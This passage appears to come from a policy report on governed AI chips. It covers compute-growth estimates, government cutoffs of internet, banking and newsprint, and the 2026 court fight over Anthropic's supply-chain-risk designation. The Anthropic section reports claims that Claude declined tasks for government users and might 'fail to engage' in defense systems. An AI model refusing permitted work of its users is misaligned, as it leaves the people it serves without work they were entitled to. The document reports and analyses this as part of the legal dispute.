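The illustrative value of 2.5 for g is close to current estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100) by the end of 2025. It estimates that the stock tripled during that year, which means about 13 million of those units were new. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, the stock will reach roughly 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million at the end of 2027. The factor g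 would then fall from 3 in 2025 to about 2.7 in 2026 and 2.6 in 2027, and settle near 2.5.

Other estimates cover longer periods. Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge in chip sales after ChatGPT, and 2.3 times a year since 2019 for Nvidia's chips alone.

| Assumption | Ungoverned after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
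| g = 2.5, all new chips governed | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| g = 3.3, all new chips governed | 30% | 9% | 2.8% |
| g = 2.3, all new chips governed | 43% | 19% | 8.2% |
| g = 2.5, 90% of new computing power governed | 46% | 24% | 16% |
| g = 2.5, only Nvidia's chips governed | 63% | 48% | 42% |

The last row uses a compliance rate of 62%, Nvidia's share of the computing power that the five largest chip designers shipped in the first three quarters of 2025, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. By the third year, the compliance rate matters far more than the exact growth rate.

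Nvidia's move to Blackwell chips, which it began selling in quantity in the last quarter of 2024, gives a rough check on the model. Based on the same quarterly estimates, Blackwell made up about 54% of all the computing power Nvidia had sold since the start of 2022 by the end of its first four quarters. If Blackwell had been the first governed generation, 46% of that stock would still have been ungoverned. The simple model would have predicted 32%, because the stock grew 3.1 times over those four quarters. The ungoverned share would have been higher than predicted because Nvidia kept selling older designs, which made up about a fifth of the computing power it sold in that period. A mandate that took effect only with each new design would be delayed in the same way.

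Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* supports the table's assumption that nobody scraps old chips. Epoch AI expects retirements to have only a small effect on the total because the stock is growing so fast. As ungoverned chips wear out, their share will fall a little faster than the table shows.

The assumption that old chips stay ungoverned is less safe. Petrie and Aarne's quickest option was to modify the firmware of accelerators already in use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a law made these five companies install licensing firmware, most existing chips could come under control within months, although the firmware would be easier to defeat than purpose-built hardware. All these figures are global, and the stock in any one country may grow at a different pace.

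### What would stay outside

Companies that design their own chips would be the largest gap if control came through one vendor. Google and Amazon together supplied about 29% of the computing power shipped in the first three quarters of 2025, on the same estimates. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 0.8 million a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were also increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. A national law could require all these companies to build in the same guarantee processor, which pressure on Nvidia alone could not do.

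Someone who captured control of American chip rules couldn't control Huawei's chips, but few of those chips would be inside the United States anyway. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for about 4% of the computing power shipped in the first three quarters of 2025. Its *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese chip makers together had delivered 1.65 million AI GPUs. For an American opposition party or a small laboratory, Huawei matters mainly because Chinese developers can use its chips to build models that anyone can download.

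Smuggling would offer only a limited way around the rules. Epoch AI found trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At $25,000 each, $3 billion would buy 120,000 H100s, or 0.6% of the 20 million. A company under pressure might try to smuggle ungoverned chips into a country with a mandate, but a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips would have trouble hiding them, their electricity use and the building that houses them.

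Almost no mandate would cover gaming cards. Epoch AI also leaves them out of its totals, which cover only dedicated AI accelerators. A single gaming card can run a small AI model, and a few linked together can do more, but training a leading model on them would be slow and awkward.

Training spread over many sites, which Ansari worries could be used to evade detection, would help a rival pool whatever ungoverned chips remained. Their number wouldn't fall as their share of all chips shrank. At the earlier figure of 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip, a developer with 100,000 ungoverned chips could do a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days, or 232 if slow links between sites wasted half the effort. So a rival could go on training models of roughly the present size for years, but it couldn't keep up with a competitor whose supply was growing. With g = 2.5 and full compliance, a developer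 that held a tenth of the total stock would, after about two and a half years, have more computing power than all the ungoverned chips combined.

Finally, developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run a copy, and a captor can't recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Open-weight models are probably further behind the models that laboratories use internally, because companies deploy models internally months before releasing them, according to Forethought.

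These gaps would make it nearly impossible for a captor to deprive opponents of useful AI, because a newspaper, a court or a small party could run a six-month-old model on an old chip. They would do much less to stop a captor from keeping opponents' AI behind a favored laboratory's.

### Would a temporary lead be enough?

At today's pace of AI progress, a lead of a few months over the public would hardly decide a political struggle. Forethought worries about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI. The first laboratory to reach that point might quickly move far ahead of its competitors, and a lead of a few months could then mean an enormous gap in capability.

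Suppose that AI capability doubles every six months on some measure. The 20% throttle on a 90-day training run described earlier would delay the rival by 22.5 days and leave it about 8% less capable than a competitor on the original schedule. If AI took over the research and the doubling time fell to two weeks, the same delay would leave the competitor about three times as capable as the rival, even if both companies were making fast progress throughout.

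Nobody has observed general capability doubling every two weeks, but laboratories seem to be handing more of their work to AI agents. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Research may not speed up in proportion to that use.

The power gained from controlling the rules also depends heavily on what limits AI research. If progress comes mainly from running large experiments, a developer with throttled chips falls further behind for as long as the throttle lasts. If it comes mainly from better ideas and code, a rival could do much of the work on old ungoverned chips, and control of the rules would give less power. Which of these matters more could change as AI improves.

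An executive coup can take years of court appointments, elections and legal changes, as Venezuela's did, so an advantage of a few weeks is useful only at a critical moment or if the captor can keep renewing it. Operating licenses would let a captor renew it every ninety days, but each renewal would give the victim more evidence and more time to move to other hardware.

A hidden lead is more dangerous than a known one, because opponents who don't realize how far behind they are have no reason to call for a court order or a law in time. When Forethought published its report, no law required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. Forethought recommends that developers share how they use computing power, and governed chips, if used honestly, could make that information credible through attestation.

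### What a government can already do

A government can hurt an AI company without special chips. Police can raid a data center, and officials can press a utility to cut the data center's power. A ministry can end the company's contracts and refuse its chip supplier an export license. Governments have used similar tools to cut political opponents off from other infrastructure.

AI companies are also unusually exposed to government pressure. Epoch AI has located 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, so the large ones are not hard to find. One of them, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a government that wanted to cripple either company could start by pressuring the few companies it rents from. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay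 up to $15 billion a year for capacity that belongs to xAI, a direct competitor.

Chip rules may add little to an administration's power. If it's willing to break the law, it can already send in the police. If it isn't, courts can stop an illegal license refusal just as they would stop an illegal raid, provided someone brings them the evidence. But chip rules and police raids differ in who has to cooperate and what the target can see.

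| Tool | Who has to go along | What the target sees | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police raid | Officers, usually a judge | Everything, at once | One site at a time, inside the country |
| Power cut | The utility and its staff | Everything, at once | One site at a time, inside the country |
| Ending contracts | Procurement officials | A formal notice | Companies that sell to the government |
| Refusing export licenses | Export officials | A refusal or a long wait | Chip sales abroad |
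| Delaying operating licenses | Whoever must sign | A pending application | Every governed chip the company uses, anywhere |

Cutting the power would stop a single data center faster than letting a license expire. With chip rules, though, one act can affect chips at dozens of sites at once, including data centers abroad that domestic police can't enter. Chip rules can also cut a company's computing power partially, for example by 20%, which would be hard to do with a police raid.

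Control of chip rules would add to domestic power more because it can be used quietly than because it works quickly. A raid on a data center leads to photographs and a court case within hours, and customers notice the outage. A late license can look like slow paperwork, and a company that depends on the next renewal has a reason not to complain.

The most important difference is probably how few people are needed, which is also the closest link between chip rules and the coup argument. Officers can refuse an order, and utility workers can call a reporter. Forethought considers people's reluctance to carry out illegal orders one of the main historical checks on power, and it is alarmed by loyal AI systems because they would remove that check. Governed chips would remove it from one kind of coercion even without advanced AI, because a guarantee processor enforces any ruleset with valid signatures.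 A handful of signers, or one clerk who leaves an application in a queue, could do what once took a police unit. Forethought also notes that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labor would let them enforce laws selectively against opponents. AI could likewise staff a licensing office that examines every request from one company in exhaustive detail.

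Forethought expects many would-be usurpers to be opportunists, who act only if they happen to be able to. This weakens the claim that new powers are harmless because leaders already have others. A leader who would never order soldiers into a data center might still accept a quiet suggestion to review one company's licenses more carefully. In a country with well-run courts and a free press, though, most such suggestions might leak.

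The claim that chip rules add little power also applies only to administrations. A company has no police, utility or export office, and neither does a small faction inside the state that has obtained signing keys but can't give orders to the rest of the government. Update authority would give them a kind of coercive power over competitors and opponents that they have never had.

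## When have governments cut political opponents off from infrastructure?

Nobody has yet misused an update to a governed chip, so evidence about how people might use such a power has to come from older infrastructure. Governments have denied their opponents internet connections, bank accounts and even paper to print on. Four groups of cases are documented well enough to compare: internet shutdowns around protests and elections, the bank accounts that Canada froze in 2022, American regulators' pressure on banks over lawful customers, and Mexico's state monopoly on newsprint. Human rights groups are the main critics of the shutdowns. Conservatives have led the criticism of the Canadian and American measures, although the Canadian Civil Liberties Association also fought the freeze in court. In each case the government had a justification, and some of the justifications were good. (The US government's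 action against the AI company Anthropic is closer to the subject, but it is mainly a test of the courts and needs its own discussion.)

### Internet shutdowns

Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. They linked 125 to armed conflict, 64 to protests and political instability, and 12 to elections. Six are in both of the last two categories. They wrote for a coalition that campaigns against shutdowns, and their count includes blocks on single apps. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* tracker listed only 96 between January 2025 and January 2026.

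Governments normally impose a shutdown by instructing telecom companies to switch off or slow their own networks. In May 2025, for example, six major carriers carried out a shutdown in Tripoli, the Libyan capital, during protests against the government. The legal basis is often unclear because governments tend not to admit what they have done. According to Rosson and Anthonio, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns in 2025. They treat India as an exception because its law requires shutdown orders to be published. Officials who gave a reason cited national security or public safety, but most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties.

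In Tanzania, the authorities cut off internet access nationwide for five days during the October 2025 election, while security forces violently suppressed protests. Tanzanians filmed the violence and got the recordings out in small batches, so the blackout delayed the release of the evidence but did not prevent it. Election observers then publicly condemned the use of shutdowns for the first time, according to the digital rights group Access Now, but the election was already over.

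Togo's case is closer to throttling chips. After protests against a new constitution broke out in June 2025, the authorities blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram, YouTube and the search engine DuckDuckGo. From 1 July to 5 September they also slowed connections every day from nine in the morning until midnight, about 1,000 hours in total. Users can easily mistake throttling for a bad connection, but campaigners documented the restrictions with open measurement tools that anyone can check.

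Shutdowns are crude because a government can choose the region, the hours and the app, but can't cut off only the people who vote against it. Its supporters and the country's businesses lose service too, and Cameroon's shutdown also disrupted connections in the neighboring Central African Republic. The economic cost may still be too low to deter governments. The Internet Society estimates that shutdowns reduced global GDP by about $83 million over twelve months, or less than $1 million on average for each one on its list, though GDP doesn't measure the harm to someone who couldn't call for help.

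It is hard to say whether shutdowns keep governments in power. Egypt's government cut almost all internet access in January 2011, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later. Uganda's president began a seventh term after the authorities cut access during the January 2026 election, but there were also reports of fraud, and he might have stayed in office without the shutdown.

### Canada's frozen accounts

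Canada's government froze protesters' bank accounts for about a week in 2022. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) ruled that the government had no right to do this and called the implementation of the order "ad hoc and fraught with confusion", but the courts are still deciding the question.

In late January 2022, a convoy of truckers and other opponents of COVID-19 vaccine rules occupied the center of Ottawa. Others blocked border crossings to the United States. On 14 February, on the recommendation of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, the Governor General declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act of 1988, which no government had used before. An economic order issued the next day required banks, credit unions, insurers and crowdfunding platforms to freeze the assets of "designated persons", who included anyone engaged, even indirectly, in the assemblies the government had just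 banned.

The order gave no names, so each institution had to work out which of its customers were covered. The national police passed on information about some 57 people and organizations, and institutions temporarily froze about 257 accounts, according to the Federal Court of Appeal. Institutions also had to tell the police or the intelligence service about property they had "reason to believe" belonged to a designated person, and no warrant was required. By 22 February the police were telling institutions that the people the police had identified no longer seemed to be breaking the rules. The government revoked the emergency the next day.

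The government called its measures targeted, proportional and time-limited (CityNews, *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court*, 2026). It had grounds for alarm. Protesters had blocked the country's three busiest border crossings. At another crossing, in Coutts, Alberta, police seized 14 firearms and charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder. One group of organizers had proposed a joint committee that would take over functions of government. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold for an emergency.

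The Federal Court in January 2024 and the Court of Appeal two years later disagreed with him, holding that the government lacked reasonable grounds to find a national emergency as the Act defines it. Police had reopened the three busiest crossings under ordinary law by the day of the declaration. Both courts also held that the economic order violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The trial judge faulted the government for not requiring any objective standard before banks froze accounts, according to the local news site meadowlakeNOW. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*. The docket schedules written arguments through May 2027, so a final ruling will come more than five years after the accounts reopened.

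The protests lost momentum after the freeze, but police also arrested 196 people between 17 and 21 February, so it is unclear how much the freeze contributed. The freeze may also have been broader than the official figures show. Eyre alleges in *Trudeau's ultimate overreach* that a "blacklist" of convoy sympathizers went to thousands of brokerages and other firms. Chrystia Freeland, then the finance minister, denied in 2022 that names had been broadly distributed. Eyre's organization, the Canadian Constitution Foundation, is a party to the lawsuit.

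### American banks and unwelcome customers

The Canadian government published its order, but the US Justice Department issued no public order to drop anyone in Operation Choke Point, which it began in 2013 under President Obama. The department investigated banks and payment processors that handled transactions for merchants it suspected of fraud, using a 1989 law that lets it demand documents and seek civil penalties. A spokesman told American Banker that the purpose was to combat mass-market consumer fraud.

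*The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), a report by House Oversight Committee staff under a Republican chairman, accused the department of trying to "choke out" lawful companies, including payday lenders and gun shops, by denying them access to banking. The most concrete evidence of pressure involves the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks. Bolar (2014) quotes a letter in which an FDIC regional director told an Ohio bank that payday lending was generally "unacceptable for an insured depository institution".

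The Justice Department's internal review cleared its lawyers, finding no evidence that anyone had targeted lawful businesses or compelled banks to drop them, although some lawyers viewed payday lending "in a negative light", according to JD Supra. Both sides had an interest in their conclusions, but both may be largely right, because the review was about the department's lawyers, while the letter came from a bank regulator with its own means of pressure. A regulator can get a bank to drop a type of customer without compelling it, by telling the bank that such customers are unacceptable.

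Operation Choke Point ended after a new president took office. In August 2017, the Justice Department told House Republicans that an administration should not target law-abiding businesses because it dislikes their industry (Lucas 2017, *Trump Justice Department Ends Operation Choke Point*).

The dispute returned in August 2025, this time with the government accusing the banks. President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", meaning the denial of financial services because of a customer's beliefs or lawful business. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of documents from the nine largest. According to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*, the OCC concluded in its October 2026 final report that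 vague policies on "reputation risk" had disadvantaged customers because of their views or their lawful business, including coal, firearms and the operation of detention facilities. Smaller companies may have suffered more, because banks made exceptions for lucrative clients.

The OCC did not claim that the banks had necessarily broken the law, according to Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank "Debanking Activities"* (2026). Its findings warrant caution because it was carrying out an executive order that assumed there was a problem. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq noted that the OCC's preliminary findings did not address regulators' own role, although much of what the banks did seemed to match the criteria that examiners had applied to them.

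In April 2026, the FDIC and the OCC barred their examiners from criticizing a bank over reputation risk, even verbally, according to Mondaq's *FDIC And OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use Of Reputation Risk*. This removes one way to pressure banks quietly. But Legal 500 reports that the OCC will consider a bank's debanking record when ruling on its applications. The OCC can therefore still influence whom banks serve, and now does so on behalf of customers whom earlier regulators allegedly disfavored.

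### Mexico's newsprint monopoly

Mexico's government created PIPSA, a state paper company, in 1935, after a private monopoly had raised prices and distributed paper badly. For 55 years only PIPSA could import or manufacture newsprint, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico Allows Newspapers to Import Own Newsprint*. One party ruled Mexico throughout that time, and its governments influenced newspapers by restricting their access to newsprint and ink, paying individual journalists, and giving or withholding government advertising, according to Country Studies.

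Sources disagree about how much PIPSA's control of newsprint mattered. The Inter American Press Association's *Mexico* (1990) compared PIPSA to a sword of Damocles, a threat that could influence the press even if the government never carried it out. Nieman Reports' *The Kept Mexican Press* (1992) called the idea that the government controlled the press through newsprint a foreign misconception, and pointed instead to officials' threats to withdraw advertising. PIPSA's monopoly had ended two years earlier, but the article still denied that Mexico had a free press, so pressure through advertising was probably enough to keep many newspapers compliant without the monopoly.

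Some newspapers found ways around the monopoly. Baker (2010), in *How the Mexican Media Became Quasi-Public Servants*, writes that *El Norte* in Monterrey imported its own newsprint and that *ZETA* in Tijuana had its pages printed across the border in San Diego. The claim about *El Norte* seems inconsistent with a complete import monopoly, unless officials allowed exceptions. President Carlos Salinas de Gortari opened the border to newsprint in April 1990, with a 15% tariff.

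### What makes selective denial possible, and what limits it

The table compares the four cases with a national system of operating licenses for chips, which remains hypothetical.

| Condition | Internet shutdowns | Canada's freeze | Pressure on US banks | Mexican newsprint | Chip licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point of control | A few telecom companies | One order to all institutions | A few regulators | One state company | One set of signers |
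| Precision | Places, hours and apps | Named people | Whole industries | Single newspapers | Single chips and owners |
| Who carries it out | Telecom staff | Banks | Banks | Company staff | A licensing office |
| Way around it | Satellite links | Little while it lasted | A more willing bank | Printing abroad | Ungoverned chips |
| Visible to the public | Almost at once | At once | After a year or more | Partly | Perhaps never |
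| Harm to bystanders | Large | Fairly small | Fairly small | Small | Small |

A government needs a point of control to cut someone off, but that doesn't have to be a single supplier. According to Bolar, the FDIC regulated more than 4,500 banks, so a payday lender could meet the same objection at thousands of banks. Similarly, competition among chip vendors would not help against a national rule that covered all of them.

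Vague wording makes it easier to cut off more people. The phrases "reputation risk" and "directly or indirectly" left private companies to guess whom the government meant, and a company that has to guess will usually choose the reading its regulator would prefer. Some go further than the law requires. The OCC noted that banks under outside pressure also followed their peers to avoid seeming outside the mainstream. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory abroad before any law required it, which suggests that a chip company can also act on what it expects the government to want.

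Narrow wording had the opposite effect in Canada. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), by a law professor who assisted one of the challengers, attributes much of the government's defeat to how Parliament wrote the Act. The Act required the cabinet to meet objective criteria that judges could check and to give Parliament its reasons. It also required a public inquiry, which produced evidence the challengers used in court. A chip statute that let a regulator refuse licenses "in the public interest", without giving reasons, would leave judges with much less to examine.

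Alternative connections also limit a government's power to cut people off, but the government can try to shut those down. People who lost their ordinary connections turned to satellite internet, and Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 shutdowns of satellite services in 2025, up from four in 2024. During Iran's near-total blackout in January 2026, the government reportedly targeted Starlink, according to TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world's population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026). A government using chip licenses against a rival would have a similar reason to go after ungoverned chips.

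Courts have been slow. They ruled against Canada's freeze, and in 2025 a West African regional court declared a shutdown in Senegal unlawful, but neither ruling came in time to restore anyone's service. No court ended any of the four measures while it was in force. Governments themselves restored the internet in Tanzania, revoked the Canadian emergency and gave up the newsprint monopoly, and Choke Point ended under a new president. This is some reason to value elections and legislative oversight as much as judicial review, although elections offer little protection if the government is using the infrastructure to win them.

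### Where the comparison with chips fails

By refusing to renew operating licenses, a captor can disable chips that it has already allowed a rival to buy. PIPSA could refuse to sell a newspaper more paper, but it couldn't stop the newspaper's presses. An ordinary AI chip is like a printing press, since its owner can keep using it after relations with the supplier or the government break down. An operating license is more like newsprint, because the owner needs a new one every ninety days or so. *ZETA* could print in San Diego because PIPSA had no power there, but a governed chip shipped to another country would still need its license.

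The number of people affected would also be small. When Tanzania went offline, millions of people knew immediately, and outsiders could measure the outage. If a regulator delayed one developer's licenses, a few hundred engineers and executives might know. Customers would notice if the company's products slowed down, but not if it used its remaining chips for those products and postponed training its next model. Nobody outside the company could measure the delay, and the government's supporters would lose nothing.

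On the other hand, the victim would probably be rich and have good lawyers. The Canadian courts dismissed some of the challenges because the applicants lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the case. A developer whose own chips had stopped working would have standing and could sue on the first day.

These precedents don't show how often governments would abuse chip rules. Campaigners and investigators can miss cases in which a company quietly gave in to pressure. The Ohio bank's letter came out twenty months after the FDIC sent it, and only because a congressional committee released it. It is also hard to count the officials who had similar powers and never misused them.

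Courts can act quickly when the facts are plain. During the Canadian protests, an Ontario court ordered an end to the blockade of the Ambassador Bridge, the country's busiest border crossing, five days after it began, and police cleared the bridge two days later. Nobody disputed that trucks were blocking the bridge, but a developer with an overdue license would have to persuade a judge that the delay was deliberate, and the office that caused the delay would hold most of the evidence.

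## What does the Anthropic dispute show about courts as a check?

In March 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sued the government ten days after the President and a cabinet secretary blacklisted it. Anthropic had good lawyers and an unusually clear record of what officials thought of it, but it won in one court and lost in another, and in late November its products were still excluded from defense work. The government did not interfere with Anthropic's chips, but the case is probably the best available evidence of how American judges would treat an administration that singled out a domestic AI developer.

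### The contract dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had looser terms than commercial customers, but those terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In fall 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the largely undisputed facts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate AI. He also repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

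The department objected to a company having any say in the matter. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences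 of doing business with it.

### Two designations, two courts

The formal designation followed on 3 March and rested on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and protects national security computer systems against sabotage. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Each lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from certain defense work. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

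On 26 March, Lin blocked the February directives and the designation under section 3252 while the case before her continued. Her injunction did not require the department to use Claude or stop it from lawfully choosing another supplier. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 but agreed to hear the case quickly. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

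### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin gave final judgment on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The most important claim was retaliation for speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove it would have done the same without the criticism.

Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic, and much of the evidence came from the government. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in a post, and Hegseth accused it of arrogance in his. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in the department's four-page risk assessment that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was becoming more hostile in the press. The department had worked with the company under the same restrictions for two years without recording a supply-chain concern. On 4 March, a day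 after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

She also found that the government denied Anthropic due process by acting without giving it notice or a chance to respond. A hearing might have made a difference, since the memo misunderstood how Claude works. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, which in Lin's view doesn't describe a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The department also skipped safeguards. It never explained which milder measures it had considered, and Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although the rules assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

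The government no longer defended the ban on all commerce with Anthropic and conceded that no statute supported it. Lin did reject one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude.

### The appeals court's ruling and the dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

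Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude in this sense by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges read "manipulate" neutrally, to mean roughly to arrange or control with skill. They reasoned that the law addresses what a supplier does to a product, not its motives.

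The practical argument behind this reading is serious, because a commander who relies on software needs to know that it will work, and a refusal in the middle of an operation is equally dangerous whatever the supplier's reasons. The court pointed to occasions when Claude had declined tasks for government users, and to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the court found it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" built on Claude might "fail to engage". Michael had also testified that Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), whose brief was the only outside one supporting the government in the appeal, said that a company may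 criticize the government and decline its business, but can't embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It reasoned that the department satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic its reasons and letting the company contest them afterward. It found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not as punishment for the company's views on AI policy.

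Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she read the same list of verbs, together with the law's history, as aimed at "nefarious actors" who subvert systems through deception. (CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.) She argued that Congress did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable automatically becomes a security risk, and must accept the Secretary's demands or face designation.

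The majority has a fair textual point, because Congress wrote "any person" in one law and "an adversary" in the other. But under the majority's reading, the statute covers nearly every software supplier, since nearly all of them decide what their products will and won't do.

### Why one statute was enough

The two courts ruled on different designations, so neither decision cancelled the other. Whatever happened to the section 3252 designation, the department could keep excluding Claude from its systems and its contractors' defense work under section 4713. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) says the government "only had to win once". The California judgment removed the government-wide ban and the ban on ordinary commerce, but Anthropic needed to win both cases to get back everything it had lost in a single day.

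An administration that wanted to restrict a developer's chips might have a similar choice of legal grounds. It could cite a licensing statute, export controls and an emergency power in the same letter. The developer would have to defeat each of them, possibly in different courts, because its chips would stay disabled if one survived.

The courts also differed on how much to trust the Secretary. Lin agreed that judges owe the government deference on national security, but she wanted some articulable reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage and found none. The D.C. Circuit said that national security judgments call for more deference, and it accepted a plausible worry about what Claude might do. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company's petition quotes the majority as also treating procedural shortfalls as harmless because an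 earlier hearing "would not have affected" the Secretary's decision. Lin had rejected a similar argument. If courts generally accepted it, procedural safeguards would protect companies least against the officials most determined to harm them, because a hearing would be least likely to change those officials' decisions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that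 favored the executive.

### An argument about updates

Michael claimed in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behavior, in the middle of a military operation. That power would have been close to update authority over a governed chip. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no such power, and the government did not rebut that evidence. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model. The department and its cloud providers test the new model, and the department chooses when to install it. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes.

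This mattered a great deal to Lin because a department that controls when a new version goes in has time to investigate, so no emergency justified acting without a hearing. She added that many defense software vendors could try to slip something into an update. The D.C. Circuit weighed the same facts differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates.

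The department can keep running an old Claude model for as long as it likes, and that protection persuaded Lin. Owners of governed chips would lack it because they couldn't stay on an expired ruleset or license. The signers would therefore have the power that the memo wrongly attributed to Anthropic.

On the majority's reasoning, a private holder of those keys would clearly be a supply-chain risk if the chips served defense systems. The judges read "deny" in the statute as "to decline to grant or allow", which is what a license office does when it refuses a renewal, and they required no bad motive. An administration could use that reading to press a chip company to give up its keys. The reasoning doesn't help a developer that depends on keys held by the government, because Section 4713 protects the government from its suppliers. The developer would have to look elsewhere in the law for equivalent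 protection.

### Could a firm survive the wait?

Lin issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after the February directives. Her final judgment came six months after the directives, and the D.C. Circuit's decision came 206 days after the formal designation. The table applies those intervals to the earlier example of 100,000 chips on 90-day licenses. It measures lost work in days of full-fleet output, and each row assumes that no court had intervened earlier.

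| Court step in 2026 | Days since the government acted | Chips still working if renewals stop | Work lost if renewals stop | Work lost under a 20% throttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
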